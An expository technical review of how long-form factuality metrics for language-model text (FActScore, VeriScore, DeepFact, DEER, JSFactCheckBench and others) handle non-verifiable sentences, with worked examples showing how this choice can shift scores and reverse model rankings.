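# Non-verifiable sentences in long-form model-written text and their effect on factuality scores

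## What makes a sentence checkable, and how factuality is scored

Factuality evaluation measures how far a language model's text agrees with reliable sources. A grader can score a short answer fairly easily by comparing it with a reference answer and marking it right or wrong. But a biography or a cited research report contains dozens or hundreds of statements, usually some true and some false, so a single mark for the whole text is not very informative. Since 2023, researchers have mostly broken such texts into small pieces, looked for evidence on each piece, and reported the share of pieces that the evidence supports.

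AI companies use these scores too. OpenAI reported hallucination rates for its GPT-5 reasoning models and two older ones on FActScore, a test built on biographies, and LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts on 38 topics. With web browsing on, the rates ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 per cent.

Calculating a figure like that involves treating every piece counted as a statement of fact, but long texts also contain headings, transitions, questions, predictions, opinions and advice. A sentence is verifiable if it contains at least one statement that public sources could in principle confirm or refute, whether or not the statement is true. A bare heading is non-verifiable, so no verdict on it is correct, yet any verdict changes the score. If the true error rate is about one per cent, wrongly counting one non-verifiable sentence in every hundred as an error roughly doubles the measured rate.

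### The scoring pipeline

An invented passage from a report on a city's buses shows the difficulty on a small scale:

1. "2 Fleet costs"
2. "This section compares costs."
3. "The city bought 40 electric buses in 2023."
4. "They cost 30 million euros (Transit Office, 2024)."
5. "Maintenance costs fell by 12 per cent."
6. "That is an impressive result."
7. "The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032."
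8. "Will other cities follow?"
9. "Councils should buy electric buses."
10. "Electric buses could transform urban life."

Suppose good sources support sentences 3 and 4, and sentence 5 is false. A fact-checker has nothing to confirm or refute in the other seven at the time of writing.

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification, followed by a formula that turns the verdicts into a score. In the extraction step, a language model reads the text, often one sentence at a time, and writes out claims, which are short statements that a checker can understand without the surrounding text. For example, "They cost 30 million euros" is useless as a search query until the model replaces "They" with "The 40 electric buses that the city bought in 2023". The system then searches the web or a fixed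 collection such as Wikipedia for evidence on each claim. A verifier, usually another call to a language model, reads the claim alongside the search results and returns a verdict.

This process is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues found that an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and needs 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls, taking about 100 seconds in total. They trained one small model to extract and verify claims in a single pass. *EAVer* (2026) describes an agent that groups related claims, reuses evidence and searches only where its confidence is low. The older approach is still in use. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports a pipeline that splits medical conclusions into sentences and has GPT-5.1 break each sentence into atomic facts.

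The argument for splitting sentences into separate claims is that many sentences are only partly right. In the original FActScore study, 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) kept the whole sentence as the unit because they held that imperfect claim extraction adds noise of its own. They were checking deep research reports, the long cited reports that language-model agents write after searching many sources. One contradicted claim makes the whole sentence contradictory. If no claim is contradicted, one unresolved claim makes the sentence inconclusive. A sentence with no verifiable claim is labelled "None". Under these rules, a long sentence with one obscure detail fares as badly as a sentence with no support at all.

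For the bus passage it does no harm to treat each sentence as one claim. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims counted, and the passage has at least three precisions:

| Treatment of the seven non-verifiable sentences | Supported | Counted | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Counted as unsupported | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
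| Counted as supported | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

The text and the facts about the buses are the same in every row. The two lower rows bound the possible scores when all ten sentences are counted and the verifier judges the three factual ones correctly. A real verifier will pass some non-verifiable sentences and fail others, so its score will fall between these bounds.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

The first widely used metric of this type, *FActScore*, avoided the problem by testing systems on biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into atomic facts (short sentences that each carry one piece of information) and had annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. The score is the share of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all responses except those in which the system declined to answer. InstructGPT scored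 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5.

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact has equal weight, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting these conditions because they are specific and objective. Min and colleagues warned that the metric does not suit nuanced, open-ended or debatable material. Even in biographies, about one in six of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts they examined by hand were subjective, including a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that the system had copied from Wikipedia.

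Their figures also give an early example of how much the choice of denominator affects the score. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the request instead of checking it. For PerplexityAI, 64.9 per cent of facts were supported, 11.1 per cent unsupported and 14.8 per cent irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. These shares give the published score of 71.5 only if irrelevant facts count as failures. Excluding those facts would raise the score to about 85.

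SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Because a search engine can't resolve a pronoun like "he", SAFE added a step that rewrites vague references. It also added a step that discards claims irrelevant to the question. Its extraction prompt was FActScore's with a short task description in front. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that on more varied text, the "facts" extracted this way included a feeling ("I am 1000% better"), a triviality that any verifier would pass ("3.2 is a number") and a remark too vague to settle ("All My Sons has key themes").

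SAFE's relevance check was a poor substitute for a test of checkability. It removed claims for being off topic, so there is no particular reason to expect it to catch opinions that are on topic. When Song and colleagues ran the pipeline on five texts, the check removed 11 per cent of 211 claims. More than half of the removed claims were actually relevant, and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all.

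VeriScore, the metric that Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with modifiers such as time and place that identify the people, things or events in the real world. An event is a change of state, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993. "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state. Rajendhran and colleagues later added that reliable external sources should be able to settle the claim, and they excluded personal experiences, subjective opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. Sentences 3, 4 and 5 of the bus passage meet the definition.

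The definition does not draw a sharp line, and Song and colleagues call it a working definition. One of the claims they extracted is about a group of archaeologists who unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a sweltering summer afternoon. It describes an event and has modifiers of time and place, but it names no person or year, and they judged it too unspecific to verify. Filtering at extraction is also imperfect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed 300 VeriScore claims and both judged 24 of them not to be claims.

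### Precision and F1@K

Precision alone rewards saying little. A model that writes one safe sentence and stops can score 100 per cent. SAFE's authors therefore paired precision with a measure of quantity, and VeriScore adopted the combination under the same name, F1@K. Let $C$ be the set of claims counted in a response, $|C|$ their number, and $S$ the number of those claims that the evidence supports. Then

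$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with $F_1@K = 0$ when $S = 0$. $P$ is factual precision. $R_K$ is a recall term that rises with each supported claim until there are $K$ of them and then stays at 1. The harmonic mean of the two is low whenever either is low. For the bus passage with the seven non-verifiable sentences left out, $S = 2$ and $|C| = 3$. If $K$ is 4, recall is 0.5 and F1@4 is 0.57.

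The VeriScore paper's formula for $S$ has an extra factor of $1/|C|$, although the text beside it calls $S$ the number of supported claims. Taken literally, the formula would divide by the number of claims twice and give the bus passage a precision of 0.22 instead of 0.67. The extra factor looks like a slip. Amatya and colleagues use the plain count, as does *FactCorrector* (2026). A more important difference is that the VeriFastScore paper defines recall as $\min(|C|/K, 1)$, which also counts unsupported claims. A long and largely false answer can therefore reach full recall, and two papers can report different quantities as "F1@K".

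The choice of $K$ affects scores considerably. Song and colleagues set it, for each type of task, to the median number of claims across all the models' responses, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on LongFact with $K$ at 64 and 66.4 with $K$ at 178. Amatya and colleagues found that adding models to the comparison or removing them changed the median enough to move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

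$K$ is also a crude proxy for what an answer should contain. When $K is just a number, a model can still raise its score by repeating a correct fact, and Amatya and colleagues observed that VeriScore gives credit for supported claims that are repeated or irrelevant. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) justifies F1@K as a way to prevent the inflation by repetition that plain accuracy allows, which works there because the benchmark measures recall against a fixed reference answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces $K$ with a list of reference facts drawn from retrieved documents. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. Its main objection, that a median count is a poor estimate of how many facts a complete answer needs, applies to the capped formula above, although its complaint that recall can exceed 1 does not.

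### Four questions about a sentence

Papers use "unverifiable", "unsupported" and "not worth checking" loosely. Much of the confusion goes away if we ask separately whether a statement can be checked in principle, whether it is worth checking, whether the verifier found evidence, and whether it is true.

Whether a sentence is checkable in principle depends on its wording and a little context. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study of claims in political speeches, counts a statement as verifiable if it gives enough specific information to guide a fact-checker. "MIT is one of the best universities according to the QS ranking" does well on this test, while "MIT is a good university" does poorly. This decision doesn't require a search, and the verifiability prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) tells the model to judge from the claim alone, without external evidence. A statement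 can fail because it asserts no fact or because it asserts one too vaguely. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports both failures in existing fact-checking benchmarks, where some statements were pure opinion and others were ambiguous because they depended on a missing context or date.

Whether a statement is worth checking depends on its consequences and on who is asking. *MultiCW* (2026) calls a claim check-worthy if it matters for public policy, health or safety, if people dispute it, or if it can influence opinions and decisions. Ni and colleagues describe check-worthiness as independent of verifiability and give two examples from an earlier dataset. Its annotators labelled a tweet accusing Democrats and the media of politicising the coronavirus as check-worthy, though no evidence could settle whether they had the motives it alleges. Another tweet reported that Italy's prime minister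 had announced a national lockdown, which anyone could verify, but the annotators labelled it as not check-worthy.

Such cases are hard to label when an annotation scheme uses one scale for both whether a sentence can be checked and whether it is worth checking. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) offers the values "worth checking", "not worth checking" and "not a factual proposition", so an annotator cannot record that an accusation is both controversial and uncheckable. The two properties also overlap only partly in model-written text. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims that VeriScore's extractor had found in ChatGPT conversations and judged 64 of them worth checking. They give "Cows drink water" as an example of a claim that is not. Dropping such claims would probably lower a factuality score,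 because trivial statements tend to be true.

Whether a verifier finds evidence for a claim depends on the search and the judging model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that write long responses. On deep research reports, Huang and colleagues found that checkers that rely on search snippets often default to "unsupported" when retrieval fails; VeriScore recognised only 37 per cent of the supported sentences. A checker can also return "not enough information" when the search has found the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues traced 34 claims that had a definite correct answer but received that verdict. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and on the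 other 18 automatic validation rules overturned a definite verdict.

The word "unverifiable" can obscure the difference between a claim that cannot be checked and one whose cited source is unavailable. *Nomad* (2026), a system for autonomous research, labels a claim "unverifiable" if it has a citation but the system cannot retrieve the cited content, and gives it a score of 0.25. A claim about last year's bus purchases would get that label if its link were dead, even though it could still be checked in principle.

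These scores measure truth only indirectly. Min and colleagues deliberately measured whether a chosen source supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true, since sources can disagree and users differ in which they trust. VeriScore's verifier starts from three verdicts. A claim is supported if evidence backs every part of it and nothing contradicts any part. It is contradicted if evidence refutes at least one part and nothing supports that part. Otherwise it is inconclusive, because evidence on some part is missing or points both ways. When annotators applied these verdicts to 320 claims, they found 55 per cent supported, 2.8 per cent contradicted and 42 per cent inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive verdicts into "unsupported", and Huang and colleagues did the same when they compared verifiers.

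So most of the claims VeriScore calls unsupported are ones for which the evidence was missing or unclear, and better searching may not help much. Song and colleagues read the full web pages behind the search snippets for 15 of the inconclusive claims, which settled one. Two others were too vague to check. Further searches on the remaining twelve found weak evidence against one and nothing on the rest. Sentence 5 of the bus passage, the false one about maintenance costs, would count as unsupported whether the verifier found an audit that refutes it or found nothing.

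## Schemes for sorting sentences that cannot be checked

Seven of the ten sentences in the bus passage cannot be verified, for different reasons. "2 Fleet costs" makes no claim, "The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032" is about the future, and whether a 12 per cent saving is "impressive" depends on who is judging. Several research groups have published lists of such types, for annotators to follow or for software to apply. The lists overlap less than their similar labels suggest, and some exclude sentences that a fact-checker could check.

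### DeepFact: six types for research reports

The DeepFact benchmark, released in March 2026, comes with a list written specifically for deep research reports. Huang and colleagues collected 944 sentences from 20 reports in six fields. For 15 of the reports, doctoral students set research questions in their own specialities, three deep research agents wrote the answers, and the students checked selected sentences against the scientific literature. Working alone, the students correctly judged 60.8 per cent of hidden test sentences with known answers. After three further rounds, in which they reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of AI checkers, they reached 90.9 per cent. All the hidden sentences were verifiable, so neither figure measures how well the students recognised non-verifiable sentences.

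DeepFact's "None" label covers opinion, vague speculation, moral judgement and rhetoric. From their own trial annotations, Huang and colleagues drew up six common types, each with an example and a reason:

- Document structure and framing: the heading "3 Dataset Construction", or a sentence that announces what the next subsection will cover. Such text labels a part of the document or orients the reader, and asserts no external fact.
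- Forward-looking statements: "We will extend this method to multilingual data next year." They concern intentions, or events that have not happened yet.
- Research questions and hypotheses: "Does larger model size improve calibration?" They seek an answer and do not state one.
- Subjective judgements and opinions: "Our approach is considerably more elegant than prior work." They depend on the author's viewpoint or values.
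- Citation lists and bibliographic data: "(Smith et al., 2024)". A citation points to a source, and Huang and colleagues regard its correctness as a matter of formatting, not of truth.
- Speculative or motivational claims: "This technique could revolutionize personalized medicine." They describe a possibility or a hope, not an established fact.

The list covers most of the bus passage. Sentences 1 and 2 are structure, sentence 6 is a judgement, 7 is forward-looking, 8 is a question and 10 is speculation. Sentence 4 contains a citation but remains verifiable because it also states a price. The list has no type for advice, so sentence 9, "Councils should buy electric buses", fits under subjective judgements only if we read a recommendation as an opinion.

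The examples also suggest that the list came from scientific papers. "Our approach" and "we will extend this method" belong in a paper that reports its authors' own research, whereas a deep research report mostly describes other people's work. The typical locations that Huang and colleagues give include abstracts and sections on future work.

The six types also overlap. A hypothesis is often speculative, and a claim that a technique "could revolutionize" medicine is also about the future. This hardly matters for scoring, because every type leads to the same label, so a sentence is removed even if the annotator picks the wrong type.

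A dataset without a "None" label can contain firm verdicts on sentences with no checkable claim. Huang and colleagues tested their verifier on 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a collection of model-written answers that specialists had rated sentence by sentence. They used only sentences rated definitely correct or definitely incorrect. The verifier's verdict differed from the specialists' rating on 90 sentences, 14 of which were hedges, conversational prompts or generic advice. One was a suggestion that the user narrow the question by giving a time period or a place.

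DeepFact does not show how common uncheckable sentences are. The students avoided questions that invited forecasts or opinions. The sampling favoured sentences that were central to a report's argument or likely to be wrong, so it was unlikely to select headings and transitions.

### JSFactCheckBench: what remains after filtering

JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark from October 2026, does give counts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) started with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models. A small model, Llama 3 8B, then turned the 170 answers into claims by splitting up each sentence, replacing pronouns with names, restoring missing dates and comparisons, and adding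 context. Finally, it checked and revised each claim to make it concrete and objectively verifiable.

Three professional annotators judged every claim against up to ten web pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains. They recorded whether the pages supported the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled, and how directly the claim answered the question. They could also mark a claim "Unevaluable" if it had the form of an assertion but nobody could verify it even in principle. A fact that the pages just didn't mention, such as the exact minute the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born, counted as "not enough information" instead.

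The guidelines list four subtypes of unevaluable claim. A relative evaluation uses a word like "large" or "sufficient" without a standard, as in the claim that Japan allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students. If the claim gives the amount, 22.2 billion yen, annotators treat it as checkable, although the figure alone does not show whether the budget is large. A hypothetical conditional says what would follow from an event without asserting that the event happened, as in "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light." A metalinguistic statement is about the speaker's own position, abilities or willingness to answer, such as a chatbot's remark that it cannot give details about specific individuals. A value or normative statement says what is desirable, important or advisable, as in "The government should be more transparent."

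Of the 1,913 claims in the final dataset, the annotators found 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 unsettled. The remaining 175, or 9.1 per cent, were unevaluable. The share varied widely with the claim's role in the answer:

| Role of the claim | Claims | Unevaluable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 483 | 23 | 4.8% |
| Adds related information | 1,250 | 108 | 8.6% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 180 | 44 | 24.4% |

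Even a direct answer can be unevaluable, partly because the guidelines count "I do not know" as a direct answer. But most of the uncheckable material was in the text around the direct answers, so a benchmark that asks only for short answers would contain little of it.

The overall share of 9.1 per cent is surprisingly high, because these claims had already gone through a step meant to make them verifiable. It is close to the 8 per cent of VeriScore claims that both of Amatya and colleagues' annotators judged not to be claims. The two teams used different definitions and extraction models, so the match may be partly luck. Still, both results suggest that when an extraction model is asked for verifiable claims, roughly one in twelve of the items it returns is not one.

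The figure is also conservative, because a claim was labelled "Unevaluable" only if all three annotators chose that label. When two chose it and the third chose "not enough information", the claim went into the dataset as "not enough information". If each annotator independently recognised nine in ten unevaluable claims, the rule would keep only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, of them, and a true share of 12.5 per cent would appear as 9.1 per cent. Some of the 559 unsettled claims are probably unevaluable claims that the rule missed. However, Llama 3 8B is a weak model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might have let fewer unevaluable claims through.

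Niwa and colleagues left out the 175 unevaluable claims when they tested six language models as fact-checkers, so their experiments do not show how a verifier handles such claims.

### DEER: types based on sources

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks that grades reports partly by checking their claims against the sources they cite. In *DEER*, how a claim should be treated depends on whether it needs outside evidence and, if it does, where in the report its source appears. Combining these two properties gives six types of claim.

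| Type | Kind of claim | Example | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a citation in the same sentence | "Multi-junction solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45%", with a reference number | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation in the same paragraph or section | "This efficiency improvement is due to the layered structure." | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier paragraph or section | "These findings confirm the results of earlier solar-cell studies." | Yes |
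| D | Recaps or describes the document | "In conclusion, this paper reviewed recent advances in solar technology." | No |
| E | Needs no citation | "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy." | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | "These panels can last for 50 years without degradation." | No |

Including types B and C improves on citation checkers that look only at sentences with a reference attached. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 62.5 per cent of the claims in types A to C had their own citation. By tracing the others back to an earlier citation, the system could check about 91 per cent.

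Han and colleagues call D, E and F "non-verifiable", but the term fits some better than others. Type D mostly matches DeepFact's structure and framing. The instructions to the classifying model group widely accepted facts, an author's own findings and subjective claims under type E. A reader could confirm the example about photosynthesis in any biology textbook, but no source could confirm an opinion. A writer wouldn't normally cite a source for any of these three kinds of claim.

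Type F is the most troublesome. The claim about 50-year solar panels is specific, and a web search could well turn up durability tests that support or refute it. The type is even defined as requiring external evidence. DEER's pipeline leaves the claim out because it compares claims with the report's own sources, and this one has no source. That limit is sensible for a test of citations but a poor reason to call the claim non-verifiable, and Huang and colleagues criticise citation checking for leaving such claims out.

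The consequences depend on which of DEER's metrics one reads. Let $V$ be the number of claims in types A to C, $S$ the number of those that their sources support, and $N$ the number of claims of all six types. Then

$$\text{Claim Factuality} = \frac{S}{V}, \qquad \text{Evidence Coverage} = \frac{V}{N}.$$

Claim Factuality excludes type F claims, and Evidence Coverage counts them only in $N$. In a report with 100 claims, 60 might belong to types A to C, 20 to types D and E, and 20 to type F. If sources support 54 of the 60 and all 20 unsourced type F claims are false, Claim Factuality is 54/60, or 90 per cent. Checking the type F claims on the web as well would lower the score to 54/80, or 67.5 per cent.

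Evidence Coverage of 60 per cent is some warning, but it would be the same if the 20 unsourced claims were all true or if they were harmless recaps. The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. If the writer deleted the citations from the six unsupported claims, and no other citation seemed to cover them, those claims would become type F. Claim Factuality would then rise to 100 per cent, while Evidence Coverage would fall only to 54 per cent.

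A third metric, Information Amount, counts supported claims of types A to C and all claims of types D and E, which are not checked. Every 15 claims add one point, up to ten points, so 15 recaps or opinions add as much to the score as 15 supported findings.

### VERIFY: types of content in a conversation

Ordinary chatbot answers contain kinds of text that research reports mostly lack. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from real user requests, often for travel itineraries, medical information or recipes. Its checking pipeline, VERIFY, breaks each answer into "content units". A language model labels each unit as a fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer, question or some other type, and only facts and claims go on to a web search. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues exclude questions and disclaimers, reasoning that these give context for the conversation or describe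 the model's abilities.

This scheme uses "claim" in an unusual sense, to mean a statement that may be subjective and depends on context, such as that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". An objective statement, such as the bandwidth of one of the cards, is called a fact. Checking the claim requires both bandwidths and some idea of what counts as small. JSFactCheckBench's annotators might well call such a statement unevaluable, whereas VERIFY searches for evidence and returns the verdict "undecidable" if the evidence is not decisive.

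That verdict has a cost. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compute a hallucination score

$$H = \frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $U$ is the number of unsupported units, $D$ the number of undecidable ones and $V$ the number of facts and claims together. An answer with 21 supported facts and no claims scores 0, which is the best possible result. Add four opinions that the search cannot settle, and the score becomes 0.5 × 4 / 5, or 0.4, although the answer contains no error.

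The treatment of subjective statements seems to have affected a comparison between two Llama 3.1 models. The 405-billion-parameter model did no better on factual precision than the 70-billion-parameter model, and sometimes did worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's more subjective style, which led to more undecidable units. A scheme that set subjective statements aside might have put the larger model ahead.

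### Older schemes from political fact-checking

Well before anyone scored chatbots in this way, fact-checkers were sorting sentences to find the few statements in a speech or debate that deserved a journalist's time. ClaimBuster, a system from 2017, divided claims in US presidential debates into non-factual, unimportant factual and check-worthy factual. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, developed a finer scheme with professionals at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and had crowd workers apply it to sentences from political television programmes. It has seven categories: personal experience, quantities in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that are not claims. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* adopted all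 seven for debates in the Israeli parliament and added an eighth, irrealis mood, a linguist's term for language that presents an event as wished for, imagined or commanded, not as real. The paper's appendix defines the seven inherited categories but not the new one.

Most of the Full Fact categories classify claims by subject and give little indication of why a sentence might be uncheckable. The scheme marks checkability separately. The exception is personal experience, which by definition covers claims that public information cannot settle, such as "I can't save for a deposit." Annotators did not always follow this definition. The parliamentary annotators assigned the category to a minister's recollection of having worked on road safety as a member of parliament, although they also marked the statement as worth checking and parliamentary records could presumably settle it.

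The newer schemes draw on these older ones more for how they pose the problem than for their specific categories. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite the Full Fact work on how subjective check-worthiness is, but take their definition of a verifiable statement from Ni and colleagues. Huang and colleagues adapt their verdicts from VeriScore, but derive their six non-verifiable types from their own annotation.

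### Where the schemes disagree

| Scheme | Material sorted | Main basis for sorting | Material set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster (2017) | Claims in US presidential debates | Factual content, then importance | Non-factual and unimportant claims |
| Full Fact (2018) | Sentences from British political television | Subject of the claim | Non-claims, and claims marked as not checkable |
| VERIFY (2024) | Units of chatbot answers | Role in the conversation | Instructions, disclaimers, questions and other non-factual units |
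| Parliamentary scheme (2025) | Claims in Israeli parliamentary debates | Subject, grammar and importance | Questions, other speech acts, and claims not worth checking |
| DeepFact (2026) | Whole sentences in deep research reports | Mostly function in the document | Framing, plans, questions, opinions, citations, speculation |
| DEER (2026) | Claims in deep research reports | Need for a source, and its location | Recaps, opinions, common knowledge, unsourced assertions |
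| JSFactCheckBench (2026) | Claims extracted from chatbot answers | Wording and grammar | Relative evaluations, conditionals, remarks about the speaker, value statements |

These schemes can classify the same sentence very differently. DEER's instructions include a worked example in which the remark "This is crucial" follows a cited finding that urban green spaces can lower air temperatures by up to 2 °C. The instructions assign the remark to type B, so the checker will look for support in the cited studies. This fits poorly with DEER's own definitions, which place subjective claims in type E. DeepFact's annotators would presumably call the remark a subjective judgement and label it "None". Under the JSFactCheckBench guidelines, a statement that something is important is a value statement and therefore unevaluable. VERIFY would probably treat the remark as a "claim" and search the web.

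These differences follow from what each scheme sorts by. DeepFact and VERIFY sort largely by what text does in its document or conversation, so their types reflect the genre, such as headings and reference lists in reports and disclaimers in chatbot responses. JSFactCheckBench sorts by how a claim is worded, so a small change can affect whether the claim counts as checkable, as adding a figure does for the claim about the scholarship budget. Under DEER, adding a citation can have the same effect. The sentence about 50-year solar panels becomes type A when it has a citation, and the system then checks it. DeepFact's annotators would treat it as an ordinary factual claim either way.

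Some of the schemes don't clearly cover predictions. "The city will replace its whole fleet by 2032" is non-verifiable under DeepFact, and the Full Fact scheme has a category for it. The only predictions JSFactCheckBench covers are those that depend on a condition, so its annotators would have to decide whether the sentence asserts a fact that the evidence leaves unsettled. How DEER treats the sentence depends on whether the report cites the city's plan.

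The schemes also differ in how they treat common knowledge. DEER excludes it from Claim Factuality, along with opinions. The parliamentary researchers similarly instructed GPT models to classify both "The sun rises in the east" and a preference for chocolate ice cream as "not worth checking". DeepFact and VERIFY do not exclude common knowledge.

The size of the unit being judged matters as much as the sentence types. Suppose a report states, "The city bought 40 electric buses in 2023, which is impressive." DeepFact gives the whole sentence one verdict, based on the purchase. DEER and JSFactCheckBench split such sentences, so "The purchase is impressive" becomes a separate claim that a labeller has to recognise as an opinion. A good labeller therefore matters more in a pipeline that splits text into claims than in one that judges whole sentences, because splitting creates uncheckable items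 that were not separate sentences in the original text.

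## How non-verifiable sentences raise or lower a score

Whichever scheme a factuality metric uses, its labeller will mistakenly count some items that nobody could check and leave out some claims that a fact-checker could have checked. Either mistake can raise or lower the score, and simple arithmetic shows the direction and size of the change.

### Counting items that nobody can check

Suppose a metric counts $N$ items, and a share $\lambda$ of them are non-verifiable. Let $p$ be the true precision, meaning the share of the checkable claims that a perfect verifier would mark as supported. Let $q$ be the pass rate, the share of the non-verifiable items that the verifier marks as supported. If the verifier judges the checkable claims correctly, it marks $(1-\lambda)Np$ of those and $\lambda Nq$ of the others as supported. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the measured score $m$ and its error:

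$$m = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda q, \qquad m - p = \lambda\,(q - p).$$

The score falls when $q$ is below $p$ and rises when $q$ is above it. With $\lambda$ at 0.7 and $p$ at 0.67, the formula gives the bus passage a score of 0.2 if none of the non-verifiable sentences pass and 0.9 if all of them do. If two-thirds of them could pass, the score would be exactly right, even though seven of the ten verdicts would be meaningless.

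When $q$ is low, accurate models lose the most. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and $q$ at 0.2, a model with a true precision of 0.95 scores 0.875, a loss of 7.5 points, while one at 0.60 scores 0.56, a loss of 4. The effect on error rates is proportionally larger. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and $q$ is 0.2, its measured error rate rises from 1 to about 5 per cent, and about four-fifths of its apparent errors are items nobody could check.

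The pass rate depends on the kind of item. Song and colleagues found two examples in the output of SAFE's extraction step: the tautology "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", which should pass easily, and "As always, there is some disclaimer", which contains nothing specific to search for. Advice can also pass. Huang and colleagues' verifier marked the suggestion in ExpertQA to narrow a question as supported, because guides to research methods recommend doing so. The $q$ in the formula is an average over all such items, so the scores of two models with the same $\lambda$ can have errors in opposite directions if one model writes more tautologies and the other more opinions.

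$\lambda$ is also hard to measure because it describes the extracted items, not the original text. SAFE's method extracted from a passage about Longwood House that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last two items came from a single opinion. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore on the same responses produced identical claim lists less than half the time, so $\lambda$ can change between runs on the same text.

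### How a ranking can reverse

If $\lambda$ were the same for every model, these errors would shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. But models differ in how much they advise, speculate and comment. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B and also more inclined to give opinions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision $p$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Non-verifiable share $\lambda$ | 0.30 | 0.05 |
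| Measured score if $q$ = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Measured score if $q$ = 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Measured score if $q$ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

If the verifier passes 20 per cent of the non-verifiable items, the less accurate model scores eight points higher than the more accurate one. The more accurate model scores higher only when the verifier passes more than 52 per cent of these items.

$\lambda$ can differ between models even under a single extractor. Song and colleagues read claims that VeriScore had extracted from stories and judged 17 per cent uncheckable for Gemma-2B and 29 per cent for GPT-4o. Fiction is an extreme case, but even a small difference matters when models have similar scores. Amatya and colleagues compared an untrained model with three versions trained for factuality, and their precision on biographies ranged only from 33.8 to 35.1 per cent. At that level, if every non-verifiable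 item fails, a four-point difference in $\lambda$ moves the score by 1.4 points, which is more than the 1.3-point range across the four models.

FactBench's comparison of Llama 3.1 models may be a real case of distortion, since a subjective style seems to have lowered the larger model's score. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found the same pattern with every evaluation method they tried, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they gave every method the same content units, including the subjective ones.

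Giving verifiers the same sentences is still useful for comparing them. *ElementCheck* (2026) runs VeriFastScore on the same verifiable sentences as its own method, so sentence selection cannot explain any difference between their results. But when the methods are used to rank the models that wrote the text, the labeller's mistakes affect every method.

The counts that Niwa and colleagues reported for JSFactCheckBench can go straight into the formula. Here are the resulting precisions, with unsettled claims counted as unsupported:

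| Role of the claim | Unevaluable claims left out | Counted as unsupported | Counted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 54.3% | 51.8% | 56.5% |
| Adds related information | 54.7% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 39.7% | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| All claims | 53.5% | 48.6% | 57.7% |

The gap between the last two columns always equals $\lambda$, so it is widest for the irrelevant claims. These look almost as reliable as direct answers if the unevaluable claims all pass, and far worse if they all fail. These are the extremes, and a pass rate near one-half would leave the overall score almost unchanged.

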